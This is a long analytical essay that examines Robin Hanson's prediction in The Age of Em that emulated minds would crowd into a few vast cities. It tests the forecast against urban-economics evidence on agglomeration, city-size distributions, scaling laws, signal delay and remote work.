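# Robin Hanson's forecast of giant em cities

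## What Hanson predicts and what he assumes

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University with a master's degree in physics. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he tries to work out what society would look like if engineers could cheaply copy human minds onto computers. He calls the copies ems, short for brain emulations. He predicts that most ems would crowd into a few dense, hot cities, and that each city would act as a state. In a 2015 article, he had said there might be only one such city.

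The *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* describes many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, filling a few tall cities. Racks of computer hardware would take up about half the volume, and pipes for cooling and transport the other half. Ordinary humans would live far away, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments in the em economy. The cities would look harsh from outside, but most ems would work and play in virtual reality and rarely see this. Hanson expects this era to come within the next hundred years or so and to be brief, lasting perhaps a year or two by the calendar before something stranger replaces it. During that time, the economy might double every month.

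### Copies, speeds and wages

To make an em, someone would scan a particular person's brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that processes signals the same way. A good em would respond much as the original person does, so an employer could talk to it and persuade it to take a job. The journalist Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, writes that this requires fast, cheap computers; fast, cheap brain scanners; and good models of brain cells. The engineers have to know how each kind of cell behaves, but they don't need a theory of how the brain produces thought, because copying the wiring also copies the person's skills and habits.

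Once one em exists, adding a second costs only the hardware to run it. The copy starts with the same memories and skills as the original, and the two then diverge. Many copies would be what Hanson calls spurs, which work on a task for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, over a range from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. His typical em is a kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed and so lives through about two years and nine months in one calendar day.

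Copying also drives wages down. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), a mostly admiring critique by a psychiatrist, imagines a company that fills a thousand programming jobs by copying one excellent programmer a thousand times. As long as the job pays more than it costs to run another em, somebody gains by making one more copy, and each copy lowers the wage until it is near the cost of hardware. Hanson estimates that once a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs, and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. A worldwide agreement to limit copying could prevent this, but he thinks it would be hard to enforce.

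Hanson's blog post *Age of Em Criticism* answers two early reviewers who questioned this. Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer, suggested that copying oneself might become taboo. The economist Peter St Onge pointed out that an em costs far less to run than a human costs to keep, and doubted that the value of human-like labour would fall that far. Hanson replied that taboos against having children did not stop labour from being worth very little for most of pre-industrial history. This is a fair answer to Kingsland but a weaker one to St Onge, because past wages stopped falling at the cost of feeding a person, and the floor for ems is much lower.

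In a comment on the economics site Econlib (2016), Hanson wrote that an em economy would mostly produce what ems need to subsist, such as computers, energy, cooling, structure and communication. Ems on low wages could not pay much for extra space, and they would have to live wherever their work earned the most after those expenses.

### What sets the size of a city

Cities exist because people gain from being near one another. In his *Introduction* to a book on agglomeration economies, Glaeser (2010) defines them as the benefits that come when firms and people locate near one another, and traces all these benefits to savings in transport costs. Congestion costs work against these benefits. In *The Economics of Urban Density*, Duranton and Puga (2020) credit density with higher productivity and more innovation, but note that it makes living and moving around more expensive and concentrates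 exposure to pollution and disease.

A woman who repairs violins in a small town may have too few customers and fill her week with other work. In a big city she can repair violins all day, get better at it, and buy her wood and strings from a nearby shop. These benefits are called agglomeration economies. She also pays more rent and spends an hour on the bus, which are congestion costs.

Economists measure the strength of such effects with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one percent. If a worker is 0.1 percent more productive in a city that is one percent larger, the elasticity of her output with respect to city size is 0.1. She would then be about 7 percent more productive in a city twice the size, since 2 to the power 0.1 is roughly 1.07.

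The whole forecast turns on one rule: a city's size settles where the gain from more neighbours equals the cost of more crowding. Urban economists call this balance the "fundamental tradeoff" of their field, as Duranton (2020), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cities*, explains. A little algebra shows why it matters so much here. Suppose that in a city of N people each person produces A × N^a, and that crowding costs each person C × N^b, with b larger than a so that crowding eventually wins. The size that leaves residents best off is then

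N = (aA / bC)^(1/(b − a)).

If, for illustration, a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, halving the crowding cost C makes the best city size 2^5, or 32, times larger. When the two exponents are close together, a modest fall in C greatly increases the best size. Hanson claims that C would fall in this way for ems because they could meet in virtual reality without travelling.

### One assumption, then ordinary science

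Hanson makes one very large assumption, that brain emulations are cheap, and otherwise tries to be as conventional as he can. He applies consensus physics, engineering, economics and psychology to a single scenario. When a detail is uncertain, he picks the most likely value, or a simple one that makes further analysis easier. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. The Age of Em presents the result as a baseline from which to project variations, and calls its conclusions "educated and often weak guesses".

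Hanson's forecast of giant cities depends heavily on his assumption of light regulation. Governments today zone land, limit the height of buildings and control who may move in. The economist Bryan Caplan, in an essay on Econlib, argued that something as simple as zoning could hold back the growth Hanson expects. He anticipated the reply that the em economy would start wherever the rules were most favorable, and answered that even those places have plenty of hurdles. Hanson had suggested a reason for more optimism in *Em City By Combo Auction*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, which is that places competing to host the first em cities may be unusually open to new institutions. One such place would be enough, but it would have to be permissive from the start, because an era that lasts a year or two leaves no time for ordinary planning delays.

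Hanson developed the city forecast on his blog. *Em City By Combo Auction* already describes city centres full of computers, where ems in virtual bodies do office work and hold meetings while their brains stay in place. In *A City Is A Village Of Villages*, Hanson noticed a pattern in the size of human communities that suggested em communities of about a trillion. He said he had already reached a similar figure from how little space ems need and how little they have to travel. The 2015 article focused on the trade-off between the advantages and disadvantages of city size, and the book, published in June 2016, includes a chapter on cities.

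A revised paperback came out in 2018 with 18 percent more words and 42 percent more citations. Hanson's *Age of Em Paperback*, which reprints the new preface, lists the only new sections as Anthropomorphize, Motivation, Slavery, Foom and After Ems. None of them is about cities, so any change to the urban argument was an addition to an existing section.

### Whether ems come first

Hanson's forecast depends on ems arriving while other kinds of AI are still weak, because employers would otherwise have little reason to run billions of emulated people. He therefore assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which leaves a long period of high demand for em labour.

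He reached this estimate by informally asking experienced AI researchers how far their own specialties had come in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. Alexander reports that Hanson concluded human-level AI would probably take at least 400 years, as the slower rate implies. At the same rates, AI would get 25 to 50 percent of the way in the century or so that Hanson allows for ems to arrive, which fits "less than halfway".

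Alexander thought this was badly lopsided. Published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers gave estimates of less than fifty years, but Hanson set them aside in favour of his own conversations. For emulation, he relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and asked no neuroscientists. Alexander also argued that engineers seldom succeed by copying biology. Cars do not have muscles, for example, and the Wright brothers' plane did not flap its wings. In 2016 the team behind the leading attempt to simulate a nematode, a worm with very few neurons, was still reluctant to claim that its model behaved much like the worm. The physicist Richard Jones, whom Hanson quotes in *Age of Em Criticism*, went further. He argued that evolution did not design the brain with a clean digital layer that an engineer could copy, so an emulation would need a molecularly accurate model of how the brain develops and changes.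 Hanson replied that brain scientists do find familiar design principles in brains, even though brains evolved.

Alexander was right that AI would arrive before emulation, and Hanson's first premise has failed. By late 2026 AI systems write software, prove theorems and carry out long office tasks, and none of them emulates anyone's brain. Hanson expects most ems to do office work too, but emulation is nowhere near that point. By 2025 neuroscientists had mapped the wiring of a whole fruit fly brain, about 140,000 neurons, and of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a wiring map is still a long way from a working model.

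Hanson never treated this scenario as certain. In a passage quoted by Alexander, he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and in at least 10 percent without that condition. Taken at face value, these figures imply about a one in three chance that the assumptions would hold. In *Age of Em Paperback*, his 2018 post announcing the revision, he claimed only at least a 5 percent chance that something like emulations would be the first human-level machine intelligence and that the book would be mostly right about what followed. Even 5 percent now looks too high. The reasoning about cities can still be sound as a conditional, but it needs a new account of who would pay to run so many ems.

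### Whether ems stay human

The second premise is that ems remain enough like people for evidence about human cities to apply to them. Caplan challenged this by asking why employers who copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of humans would not pick the most robot-like ones, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. In a follow-up on Econlib, he concluded that ems would differ only modestly from other AI.

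A more radical objection is that ems would not remain as they were when scanned. An em is software, so the em or its employer could rewrite it. Alexander expected employers to give ems the equivalent of permanent, precisely targeted stimulants, and perhaps to take control of their reward centres, until nothing recognisably human remained. One commenter on Econlib could not imagine anyone emulating a brain without first learning how every component worked, and thought the builders would remove self-awareness.

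Hanson bases his reply on how ems are made. Engineers copy the brain's wiring without understanding it, so brains remain too complex and poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks. He told the commenter that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that could be removed without breaking the rest.

This is convincing for the first ems but less so for later ones. As Alexander points out, researchers could run experiments on thousands of identical copies and restore any that went wrong from a backup. Hanson's own scenario makes the problem worse, because the era lasts only a year or two on the calendar but would feel like several millennia to a typical em, which is a long time for brain science to go without advancing much.

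The forecast of giant cities could still hold even if much of this is true. A docile workaholic on simulated stimulants still has to find suppliers, settle problems with colleagues and learn new methods, and all of that may go better with more neighbours. Caplan's point is a stronger objection to Hanson's chapters on love and religion. The urban argument depends on workers differing enough to be worth meeting, but Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of only about a thousand people. Asked whether so few could fill every kind of job, he replied in the comments to *Age of Em Criticism* that they could, if employers could train and adjust each of them in a thousand different ways. That might well cover the jobs, but the measured gains from city life come from people who grew up separately and know different things. A million variants of a thousand minds may have less to teach one another.

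## City sizes from foragers to industry, projected to ems

Most foragers lived in bands of 20 to 50 people. Most farmers lived in villages of roughly 500 to 2,000, and most people in industrial societies now live in metropolitan areas of 100,000 to 10 million. Hanson noticed that the middle values, about 30, 1,000 and a million, roughly square at each step. He calls a village a band of bands and a city a village of villages. Squaring a million gives a trillion, his figure for an em community.

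In *A City Is A Village Of Villages*, Hanson also traces the pattern back to extended families of about six, and gives a range for em cities of ten billion to a hundred trillion, the squares of 100,000 and 10 million.

### Three points and a trillion

Three data points are very few for a projection that multiplies community size by a million, and the middle one is uncertain because, as Hanson says, good data on farming communities are hard to find. If the typical village had 500 people instead of 1,000, which is still within his range, the step from band to village would raise community size to the power 1.83, and the step from village to city would raise it to the power 2.22. Applying those powers to a city of a million gives em cities of roughly 90 billion and roughly 20 trillion.

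The pattern also depends on counting people rather than households. At five people per household, the same communities number 6, 200 and 200,000 households, and each size is no longer close to the square of the one before. Counting people would be the right choice if each new community combined as many earlier groups as each group had members, but Hanson offers no mechanism for this.

The kind of community also changes from era to era. A band is a group that camps and moves together, a village is a cluster of neighbours who farm the surrounding land, and a metropolitan area is a set of places from which people can commute to the same jobs. A farmer who sold grain in a market town belonged to an economic community larger than his village.

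The newsletter essay *A Science of Cities* gives a simpler explanation of village size. If farmers will walk no more than half an hour to their fields, a village can work the land within about 2 km, or some 3,000 acres. That is enough for about 1,800 people in medieval England and about 7,500 in China, where farms were a quarter of the size. Trains and cars later let people travel farther in the same half hour, and cities grew. This explanation doesn't involve squaring, but it supports Hanson's broader claim that easier travel makes communities larger, which matters more to his forecast than the trillion figure does.

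A city of a trillion ems is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's estimate of the whole em population, which is many billions and perhaps trillions. At the low end, there would be too few ems to fill one such city. The pattern has to stop soon afterwards in any case. The next square is a trillion trillion, and Hanson concedes that reaching it would take far more than twenty doublings of growth, while each past era had about seven to ten.

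### How people spread across city sizes

Hanson also describes how many people live in cities of each size. In the farming era, he reports, the total number of people living in towns of a given size fell by about 25 percent with each doubling of that size, so most farmers lived in the smallest places. In rich nations today, the total stays about the same with each doubling, from towns of a few thousand up to the largest city the nation's population allows.

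The city-size exponent, which economists often write as ζ (zeta), puts this in one number. If the number of cities larger than N falls as N^(−ζ), the number of people living in cities between N and 2N varies as N^(1−ζ). Each doubling of city size therefore multiplies the number of people by

2^(1−ζ).

For farmers this equals 0.75, which gives a ζ of about 1.4. For rich nations today it equals 1, which gives a ζ of 1 (Zipf's law).

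City sizes from 2,500 to 10 million people span about twelve doublings. With the farmers' exponent, towns of under 20,000 hold about 60 percent of the population. Under Zipf's law (ζ = 1), they hold 25 percent, as do the three largest doublings. When ζ is below 1, each doubling holds more people than the one below it. If ζ fell as far again as it did from the farmers' value to 1, it would reach about 0.6, and the three largest doublings would hold about 60 percent. With a single city in the top doubling, most people would then live in about five cities, which is very close to what Hanson predicts for ems.

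Two observed values of ζ are weak grounds for predicting a third. ζ might stay near 1 because city sizes tend to settle into Zipf's law (ζ = 1) when cities of every size have the same average growth rate and random fluctuations of the same proportional size. For ζ to fall, large cities would have to keep growing faster than small ones.

In *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2026) studied satellite data from 99 countries and American census records going back to 1850. They found that large cities grow faster early in a country's urbanisation and then lose that advantage. Between 1975 and 2025, cities of over a million people grew 7.3 percent faster than the national average in less urbanised countries, and at the average rate in more urbanised ones. In a preprint of the paper, Musso and colleagues (2025) estimate that the share of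 the world's population in such cities rose from 11 to 24 percent over those fifty years, and project that it will reach 38 percent by 2100.

Their measure of concentration is roughly the inverse of ζ. They expect it to rise by 0.9 percent a decade, and at that pace ζ would take about six hundred years to fall from 1 to 0.6. The projection assumes no technological revolution, and ems would certainly be one. Still, the pattern held through the arrival of the car and the internet, which both made distance matter less.

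Spencer (2024), in *City size distributions are driven by each generation’s stay-or-leave decision*, assumes that each child stays where its parents lived with probability r and otherwise leaves. In this model ζ equals 1/r, so it cannot fall below 1, and Zipf's law is the limit in which everyone stays. But the 158 observed exponents that Spencer collects average about 1.2, with a spread of about 0.4, so some real ones are probably below 1. It is also unclear how the model would apply to ems, since employers would decide where to run each copy.

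Some of the regularity may come from how officials draw boundaries. Holmes and Lee (2010), in *Cities as Six-by-Six-Mile Squares*, examine this by replacing metropolitan areas with equal squares on a map.

Hanson has suggested that national borders hold back the largest cities, because neighbouring countries are reluctant to let a foreign city absorb their urban activity. Some evidence supports this. Gizmodo's *The mysterious law that governs the size of your city* says that Zipf's law fits the cities of individual European nations but not those of the European Union as a whole, and reports research tying the law to economic integration. Musso and colleagues also note that borders strongly constrain migration and trade.

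Open borders would let the largest cities grow, but would not by themselves move most people into them. If Zipf's law held for cities from 2,500 ems to a trillion, that range would span nearly 29 doublings in size, and cities in the top three doublings would hold only about a tenth of all ems. Hanson also needs the exponent to fall, which requires the gains from city size to rise relative to the losses.

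### What doubling a city does

Hanson takes his gains and losses from research on urban scaling, which compares cities of different sizes and fits a power law, Y = Y₀ × N^β, where N is a city's population and Y is a total such as its number of patents. If β is 1.27 for patents, doubling a city's population multiplies patents per person by 2^0.27, or about 1.21. Most of his figures match exponents in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007).

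| Quantity per person | Hanson's change per doubling | Exponent β | Cities compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +10% | 1.13 to 1.26 | China, European Union, Germany |
| Patents | +21% | 1.27 | 331 in the US |
| Serious crime | +12% | 1.16 | 287 in the US |
| New AIDS cases | +17% | 1.23 | 93 in the US |
| Roads | −11% | 0.83 | 29 in Germany |
| Electrical cable | −9% | 0.87 | 380 in Germany |

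His figure for traffic congestion, 34 percent higher costs per person for each doubling of city population, implies an exponent of about 1.42. *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (2017) reports 1.36 for delays in 101 American cities, or 28 percent more per person. *A global take on congestion in urban areas* (2016) reports about 1.58 for almost 300 urban areas worldwide, or 49 percent, assuming everyone drives. Hanson's figure is between these and is reasonable.

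The list combines entries from different countries, and not all of them apply elsewhere. Duranton and Puga note that larger cities in Europe tend to have less crime.

*The Origins of Scaling in Cities* (Bettencourt 2013) gives a theory of why output per person rises with city size. It assumes that output is proportional to encounters between residents, and that residents can just afford to travel anywhere in the city. In a city of N people and area A, encounters per person are proportional to density, N/A, while the cost of crossing the city grows with its width, √A. Setting the two in proportion makes A grow as N^(2/3). But people meet along streets and other networks, whose area grows as N^(5/6). Total output then grows as N²/N^(5/6) = N^(7/6), so output per person rises by 12 percent with each doubling of population. Bettencourt measured about 9 percent across 363 American metropolitan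 areas.

That exponent comes from the cost of moving bodies across a flat surface. Hanson expects ems to avoid most of this cost, so even if the theory is correct for human cities, em cities may have a different exponent.

The measurements are also disputed. Goff (2026), in *Urban Scaling*, reviews work on England and Wales in which most measures of income per person showed no relationship with city size. A check of fifteen datasets with several statistical methods did confirm that output rises faster than population in the United States and Brazil. Across 73 Swedish labour markets, wages were 9.4 percent higher for each doubling of population, but wages did not rise accordingly when a market grew, except in the very largest.

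The Swedish result matters for Hanson's projection because he applies a comparison between cities to the growth of a single city. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) shows that the exponent across cities can differ widely from the average exponent within them, and that the two are equal only if differences between the cities happen to cancel out. For American wages from 1969 to 2015, the exponent across cities stayed near 1.13, while the average within cities was 4 to 5. Nationwide wage growth probably explains much of the higher figure, so the within-city exponent is no better a guide to the effect of city size.

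### How much would carry over to ems

A city that grows from 10 million residents to a trillion doubles about 16.6 times. At Hanson's rate of 10 percent per doubling, output per person rises about 4.9-fold, while congestion costs per person, at his 34 percent per doubling, rise about 130-fold. Someone who now loses ten minutes a day to traffic would lose more than 21 hours a day. A city of a trillion commuters is therefore impossible on his own numbers, and his forecast depends on ems avoiding nearly all of these congestion costs.

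Economists usually find a smaller gain in output. In *Are Big Cities Important for Economic Growth?*, Turner and Weil (2025) collect six estimates of the elasticity of output or wages with respect to city size. The estimates range from 3.7 to 13 percent, but four are at most 5.1 percent, and Turner and Weil prefer 4 percent. An elasticity of 3 to 5 percent means that output per person rises 2 to 3.5 percent each time city size doubles. Over the same 16.6 doublings, it would be multiplied by only 1.4 to 1.8.

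One reason for the gap is sorting. If the best violin repairers move to the big city, average pay there goes up even if the city does nothing for their work. To remove this effect, economists follow the same workers as they change cities. In a French study that Turner and Weil cite, this lowers the elasticity of wages from 5.1 to 3.7 percent. Goff describes another French study, which measured density instead of size. Correcting for able workers and productive places attracting one another lowered its elasticity from about 5 percent to 2.7, and correcting for spillovers from neighbouring areas lowered it to 2.

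Only the part of big cities' productivity advantage that city size causes would carry over to ems. Sorting moves able workers between places without making them more productive, and an employer could run copies of the same excellent worker in any city. If nearly everyone lived in a few cities, those cities would also have hardly anywhere left to draw talent from.

Learning is a harder case. Spanish workers' pay grows faster with experience in big cities, and they keep the benefit when they leave. Duranton and Puga report that this accounts for about half of the total pay gain, and that workers get the other half as soon as they move in. The city causes both halves. But an employer could train one em in a giant city and then run thousands of copies in smaller ones, so the learning half might not keep many ems in giant cities.

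The evidence on invention supports Hanson better. Turner and Weil find that the exponent relating patents to population across American cities rose from 1.11 in 1900 to 1.41 in 2010, so the lead of big cities has grown during the industrial era. But much of that lead reflects where inventors live. The study they trust most follows individual inventors and finds that doubling the number of other inventors in the same field and area raises an inventor's output by about 4 percent (an elasticity of about 0.06), compared with Hanson's 21 percent for patents and city size.

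Turner and Weil also calculate what would have happened if no American city had gained any benefit from growing past a million people since 1900. Output in 2010 would have been only 8 percent lower, even though the 52 affected metropolitan areas held 58 percent of the population. They do not count savings from reduced congestion.

A 1.4-fold advantage could still be decisive for ems, because firms that pay wages near the cost of hardware have little room to be less productive than their rivals. But much smaller extra costs would cancel a 1.4-fold gain than a 4.9-fold one. Duranton and Puga add that the net benefits of city size rise to a fairly flat peak before falling, so a city can be moderately too small without losing much.

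### Industrial cities grew, but spread out

Industrialisation is Hanson's best precedent for the claim that cities grow when crowding has fewer drawbacks. The share of people living in cities rose from a few percent to a majority, which he credits to less harm from crime and disease, cheaper transport, and greater gains from specialisation. The change in disease was certainly large. Duranton and Puga report that early in the nineteenth century, rural youth could expect to live eight to twelve years longer than urban youth, and that life expectancy in the cities of Europe and North America overtook that of the countryside only after 1930.

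Today's cities may be smaller than they should be. Economists used to think that cities grow too large, because newcomers ignore the congestion they impose on others. Albouy, Behrens and colleagues (2016), in *The Optimal Distribution of Population across Cities*, object that this view unrealistically assumes that all sites are equally good and that people can migrate freely. Newcomers also ignore the benefits they bring to others, which tends to make cities too small. Duranton and Puga cite two different models in which relaxing planning rules in the three most productive American cities to the median level would raise output by about 8 percent. They conclude that some places are too dense and others not dense enough. This helps Hanson's case for larger cities under light regulation, but gains of that size do not suggest that lighter regulation would produce cities a thousand times larger.

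History supports the forecast much less on density. Average urban densities have fallen since the nineteenth century, as trains and then cars let people live farther from work. Bettencourt's theory implies that cheaper transport makes a city of a given population cover more land, and he cites worldwide sprawl as an example. *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum*, a study of American settlements, likewise notes that cities typically expand at their thinly populated edges.

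Individual cities do not all follow the average. In historical data for 1800 to 2000 and more recent records for 1985 to 2015, Marquis and Barthelemy find that a city's built area usually grows roughly in proportion to its population, and that where the relationship changes, later residents usually take up less land each. Measurements also depend on how a city's boundaries are defined. Goff describes a study that tried about 5,000 definitions of French cities and got exponents for land area from 0.33, which means larger cities are much denser, to 1.29, which means they are more spread out.

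On the whole, cheaper travel has let people buy more space, so Hanson cannot cite industrial cities as evidence that em cities would be dense. But some causes of this spread would be absent in em cities. Planners widened streets and added parks to fight disease, and richer households wanted bigger homes, whereas ems on subsistence wages could afford little space. Turner and Weil also cite a calculation that the benefits of proximity fall off about five times faster with distance in software production than in metal fabrication. Most ems would do office work, so they would have more reason to locate close together than factory workers did.

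## Why ems would gather in one place

Traffic grows faster with city size than any other drawback on Hanson's list. His solution is for ems to meet virtually. Two ems in different towers could argue over a contract in the same virtual office, with only signals travelling between them.

### Meetings without traffic

The formula for the best city size gives a rough idea of how far congestion costs would have to fall. Suppose the best size for a city of commuters is about 10 million. Hanson's figures imply that congestion costs rise 130-fold as a city grows from 10 million to a trillion, which is about 27 times the rise in output. A trillion therefore becomes the best size only if congestion costs at any given size fall by about 96 percent. With the smaller output gains that most economists find, they would have to fall by nearly 99 percent.

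Sending a signal instead of a body might well save that much on travel, but space, power and cooling would still cost money, and cables can fill up as roads do. In a flat city of even density, where every em exchanges the same amount of data with partners scattered at random, half of all conversations cross a line through the middle. Traffic across the line therefore grows in proportion to the population N, while the line's length grows only as √N. If the city grew from 10 million ems to a trillion, each metre of the line would have to carry about 300 times as much data, but laying more optical fibre is easier than widening a road 300-fold.

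One commenter on *Em City By Combo Auction* worried that communication might not keep up with computing. Ems would then keep their own copies of the information they needed and work for long stretches of subjective time between messages. Their communities would become more self-sufficient, and they would benefit less from large cities.

Hanson also expects crime and disease to be less of a problem in large em cities than in large cities today, because well-designed computers can be very secure against theft, assault and infection. *Infrastructure*, a chapter of his book, notes that computer rooms already protect their contents especially well from fire, flood and security breaches. Ems would face new crimes, and Hanson thinks most would fear mind theft, in which someone steals a copy of an em and enslaves or tortures it. But a harm limits city size only if it gets worse with crowding. Malicious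 software spreads between cities about as easily as within one, so an em would gain little safety by moving to a small town.

A city that held much of the world's workforce would be a tempting target for physical attack. Hanson expects big cities to bring fewer small wars but more big ones. Backups stored far away could save the ems' minds, but not the hardware they ran on.

### How far apart fast minds can meet

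Hanson's test for a good virtual meeting is that signal delay should be shorter than reaction time. A person takes roughly 0.1 seconds to react, so a kilo-em takes 0.1 milliseconds. Light covers 30 km in that time. The signal has to go out and come back, so the partner can be at most 15 km away. For an em running at s times human speed, the limit is

d = (300,000 km per second × 0.1 seconds) / 2s = 15,000 km / s.

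| Em's speed, relative to a human | Reaction time | Farthest partner for a good meeting | Felt wait for a reply from the far side of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km | 0.13 seconds |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 150 km | 13 seconds |
| 1,000 (kilo-em) | 0.1 milliseconds | 15 km | 2 minutes 13 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.01 milliseconds | 1.5 km | 22 minutes |

These limits are approximate. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which cuts the kilo-em's 15 km to 10. But telephone engineers generally accept a delay of 0.15 seconds each way, and by that standard a kilo-em could talk to someone 45 km away.

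An em at human speed could meet partners across about 85 percent of the Earth's surface, so delay gives it almost no reason to live in a city. This part of the argument applies only to fast ems. One reason Hanson expects ems to be fast is that, in an economy that doubles every month, those slower than kilo-ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended. A kilo-em lives through about 82 years in a month, enough for a whole career.

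Speed also limits the city's size. For all kilo-ems to be able to meet one another, they would have to fit in a circle 15 km across, about the area of Washington, D.C. At ten times that speed, the circle has a hundredth of the area and each em needs about ten times the hardware. If the hardware is equally dense, the number of ems within reach falls a thousandfold. At a million times human speed, the top of the range over which Hanson expects costs to stay proportional to speed, partners would have to be within 15 metres of each other. An employer that wants its workers to have many potential colleagues therefore has a good reason not to run them as fast as the hardware allows.

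Delay hurts quick conversation far more than other kinds of work. A kilo-em in Lagos could send a written question to the other side of the world and get an answer in a little over two subjective minutes, plus the time the other em takes to write it, which is no worse than office email. For longer jobs, the em could send a copy of itself to hardware near the client. The signal would take at most about 67 subjective seconds to arrive, although sending a whole mind could take much longer, depending on the line's capacity. So even for kilo-ems, the 15 km limit mainly affects work that needs frequent, unplanned talk with many different partners.

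### The layout of an em city

Each extra kilometre between two ems adds about 7 microseconds to a round trip. A kilo-em experiences this as 0.007 seconds, and an em eight times faster as 0.05 seconds. Faster ems therefore gain more from a central location, and Hanson expects to find them there, along with ems whose tasks depend on many others. He expects managers and programmers to be among the fast ems.

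Hanson makes an exception for the very fastest ems, who would often be at the city's edge. This is plausibly because they run too fast to talk easily with most of the city from any location, so they gain less from being central. He also imagines very fast individuals or small teams who spend whole subjective lifetimes on one piece of software, and they would need few neighbours.

Em speeds would clump, with each common speed about eight times the next one down. The city might divide into districts by speed, because two ems can chat comfortably only if they run at similar speeds. A district for ems at 8,000 times human speed could be only about 2 km across if all its residents were to meet freely. Hanson expects faster ems to have higher status, so these districts would also separate social classes.

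High rents would lead ems to build higher and deeper in the centre, as humans do in their cities, and to use denser computers there even if each calculation cost more. Outside the centre, more ems would have physical bodies, mostly small ones, and would do jobs such as mining, harvesting and manufacturing. Moving goods would seem painfully slow to all of them. To a kilo-em, a van's 15-minute trip across 15 km would last more than ten subjective days. Hanson concludes that ems would make physical things very close to where they use them.

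### Why not spread out?

Ems have a reason to gather in cities as long as communication costs less or takes less time between neighbours. When a reader of Hanson's blog objected that ems might not need cities if they can meet through a cable, Hanson replied that communication is itself a form of transport.

Cheap communication reduces the harm from crowding, but it also lets people far away enjoy some of the gains that used to require living nearby. The best city size depends on the ratio of these local gains to the harm from crowding. If both fell by 96 percent, the best size would stay at 10 million. Hanson's forecast therefore requires the local gains to survive while the harm from crowding nearly vanishes.

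Past evidence is mixed on whether better transport and communication disperse people. Big cities kept growing after the railway and the telegraph arrived, though Victorian writers had expected both to make cities obsolete. Tranos and Ioannides found in 2020 that information technology had spread cities out, then in 2021 that wider internet use was associated with greater concentration. They attributed the difference to how each study drew city boundaries.

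Remote work since the Covid-19 pandemic is a better test, because it lets people meet without travelling. In a Hoover Institution podcast, the economist Steven Davis said that rates of working from home settled from about 2023 at three to four times their earlier level. Monte, Porcher and Rossi-Hansberg (2025), in *Remote Work and City Structure*, used mobile phone data to show that commuting trips in the largest American cities have stabilised at 60 percent of their pre-pandemic level, while trips in smaller cities have recovered fully. In their model, going downtown is more worthwhile when others go too, so a temporary shock can empty offices permanently. Ems would face the same kind of coordination problem, and where the first ems settled could influence where others settled for a long time.

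People who work remotely may still live in the same metropolitan area, so less commuting need not mean smaller cities. In *Spatial Implications of Telecommuting*, Delventhal and Parkhomenko (2026) simulate a lasting rise in remote work across 4,502 American locations. They find a complicated pattern of gains and losses, with no steady shift from dense places to sparse ones. Their results correlate with actual changes in residents, jobs and housing costs since 2019.

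Working in the same place also still helps people develop new ideas. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) examined 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications and found that remote teams were consistently less likely to make breakthroughs than on-site teams. It is hard to know how far this applies to ems. If remote teams do worse because video calls are a poor substitute for sharing a room, ems would not have this problem, because they normally work in virtual rooms. Kilo-ems could then meet from opposite ends of a city, and slow ems from opposite ends of a continent, with little loss.

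Hanson himself has made the case for dispersal. In *Remote Work Specializes*, written during the pandemic, he calls remote work his guess for the most important neglected trend of the next thirty years. He expects at least a quarter of human work to be remote by the end of that period. He thinks remote work would bring large agglomeration gains, and complains that the two most formal analyses he could find assume it brings none. If a plumber could operate a robot a thousand miles away, each stage of a repair could go to a specialist in that stage. Whole continents, or even the planet, could then work like a single huge city without anyone moving.

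This is hard to reconcile with his forecast for ems, whose virtual meetings would be far better than anything a plumber has today. The best explanation is the difference in speed. A human can hold a good conversation across 15,000 km but a kilo-em only across 15 km, so a planet-sized labour market can suit people while fast ems crowd together. *Remote Work Specializes* does name delay as an eventual limit on remote physical jobs. It also suggests that differences in working hours might stop the whole world from becoming one labour market, but that obstacle would not apply to kilo-ems, whose subjective day lasts 86 seconds and does not depend on the sun. Virtual meetings therefore remove a barrier to the size of em cities, but the need for quick replies has to be the main reason ems gather in them.

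### Linked smaller cities

Ems could also live in many medium-sized cities joined by fast connections. *Urban Networks* (Glaeser, Ponzetto and Zou, 2015) compares such networks with mega-cities. In its model, skilled workers start new firms by recombining old ideas from across the network, but especially from the firms and people in their home city. The model assumes that a larger network always makes each worker more inventive, but that a larger city may or may not.

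Merging linked cities always raises incomes if doubling everything in one city more than doubles the number of new firms there. If the number of new firms less than doubles, merging can reduce innovation, for instance because distinct local cultures disappear. People may still prefer the bigger city for its amenities, such as fine old buildings. Packing everyone onto less land is harder to justify than joining cities, because it also makes housing scarcer. It works best where builders can easily add homes.

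The model gives Hanson's forecast some support when applied to ems. Under light regulation, factories could make new hardware quickly, so "housing" for ems would be easy to add. Glaeser and colleagues also observe that places that urbanised after 1900, when transport was cheaper, tended to grow single large agglomerations, while older regions kept their scattered towns. Em cities would develop even later, so they might follow the newer pattern.

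Other features of em life favour networks of cities. Virtual amenities can be copied to any city, so a mega-city loses one of its main attractions. In the model, merging also brings larger gains when places differ, because each has something the others lack, and cities staffed by copies of the same thousand people might be very similar. The outcome then depends on whether invention within a single em city has increasing returns, which nobody can measure yet.

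### Do computers cluster the way people do?

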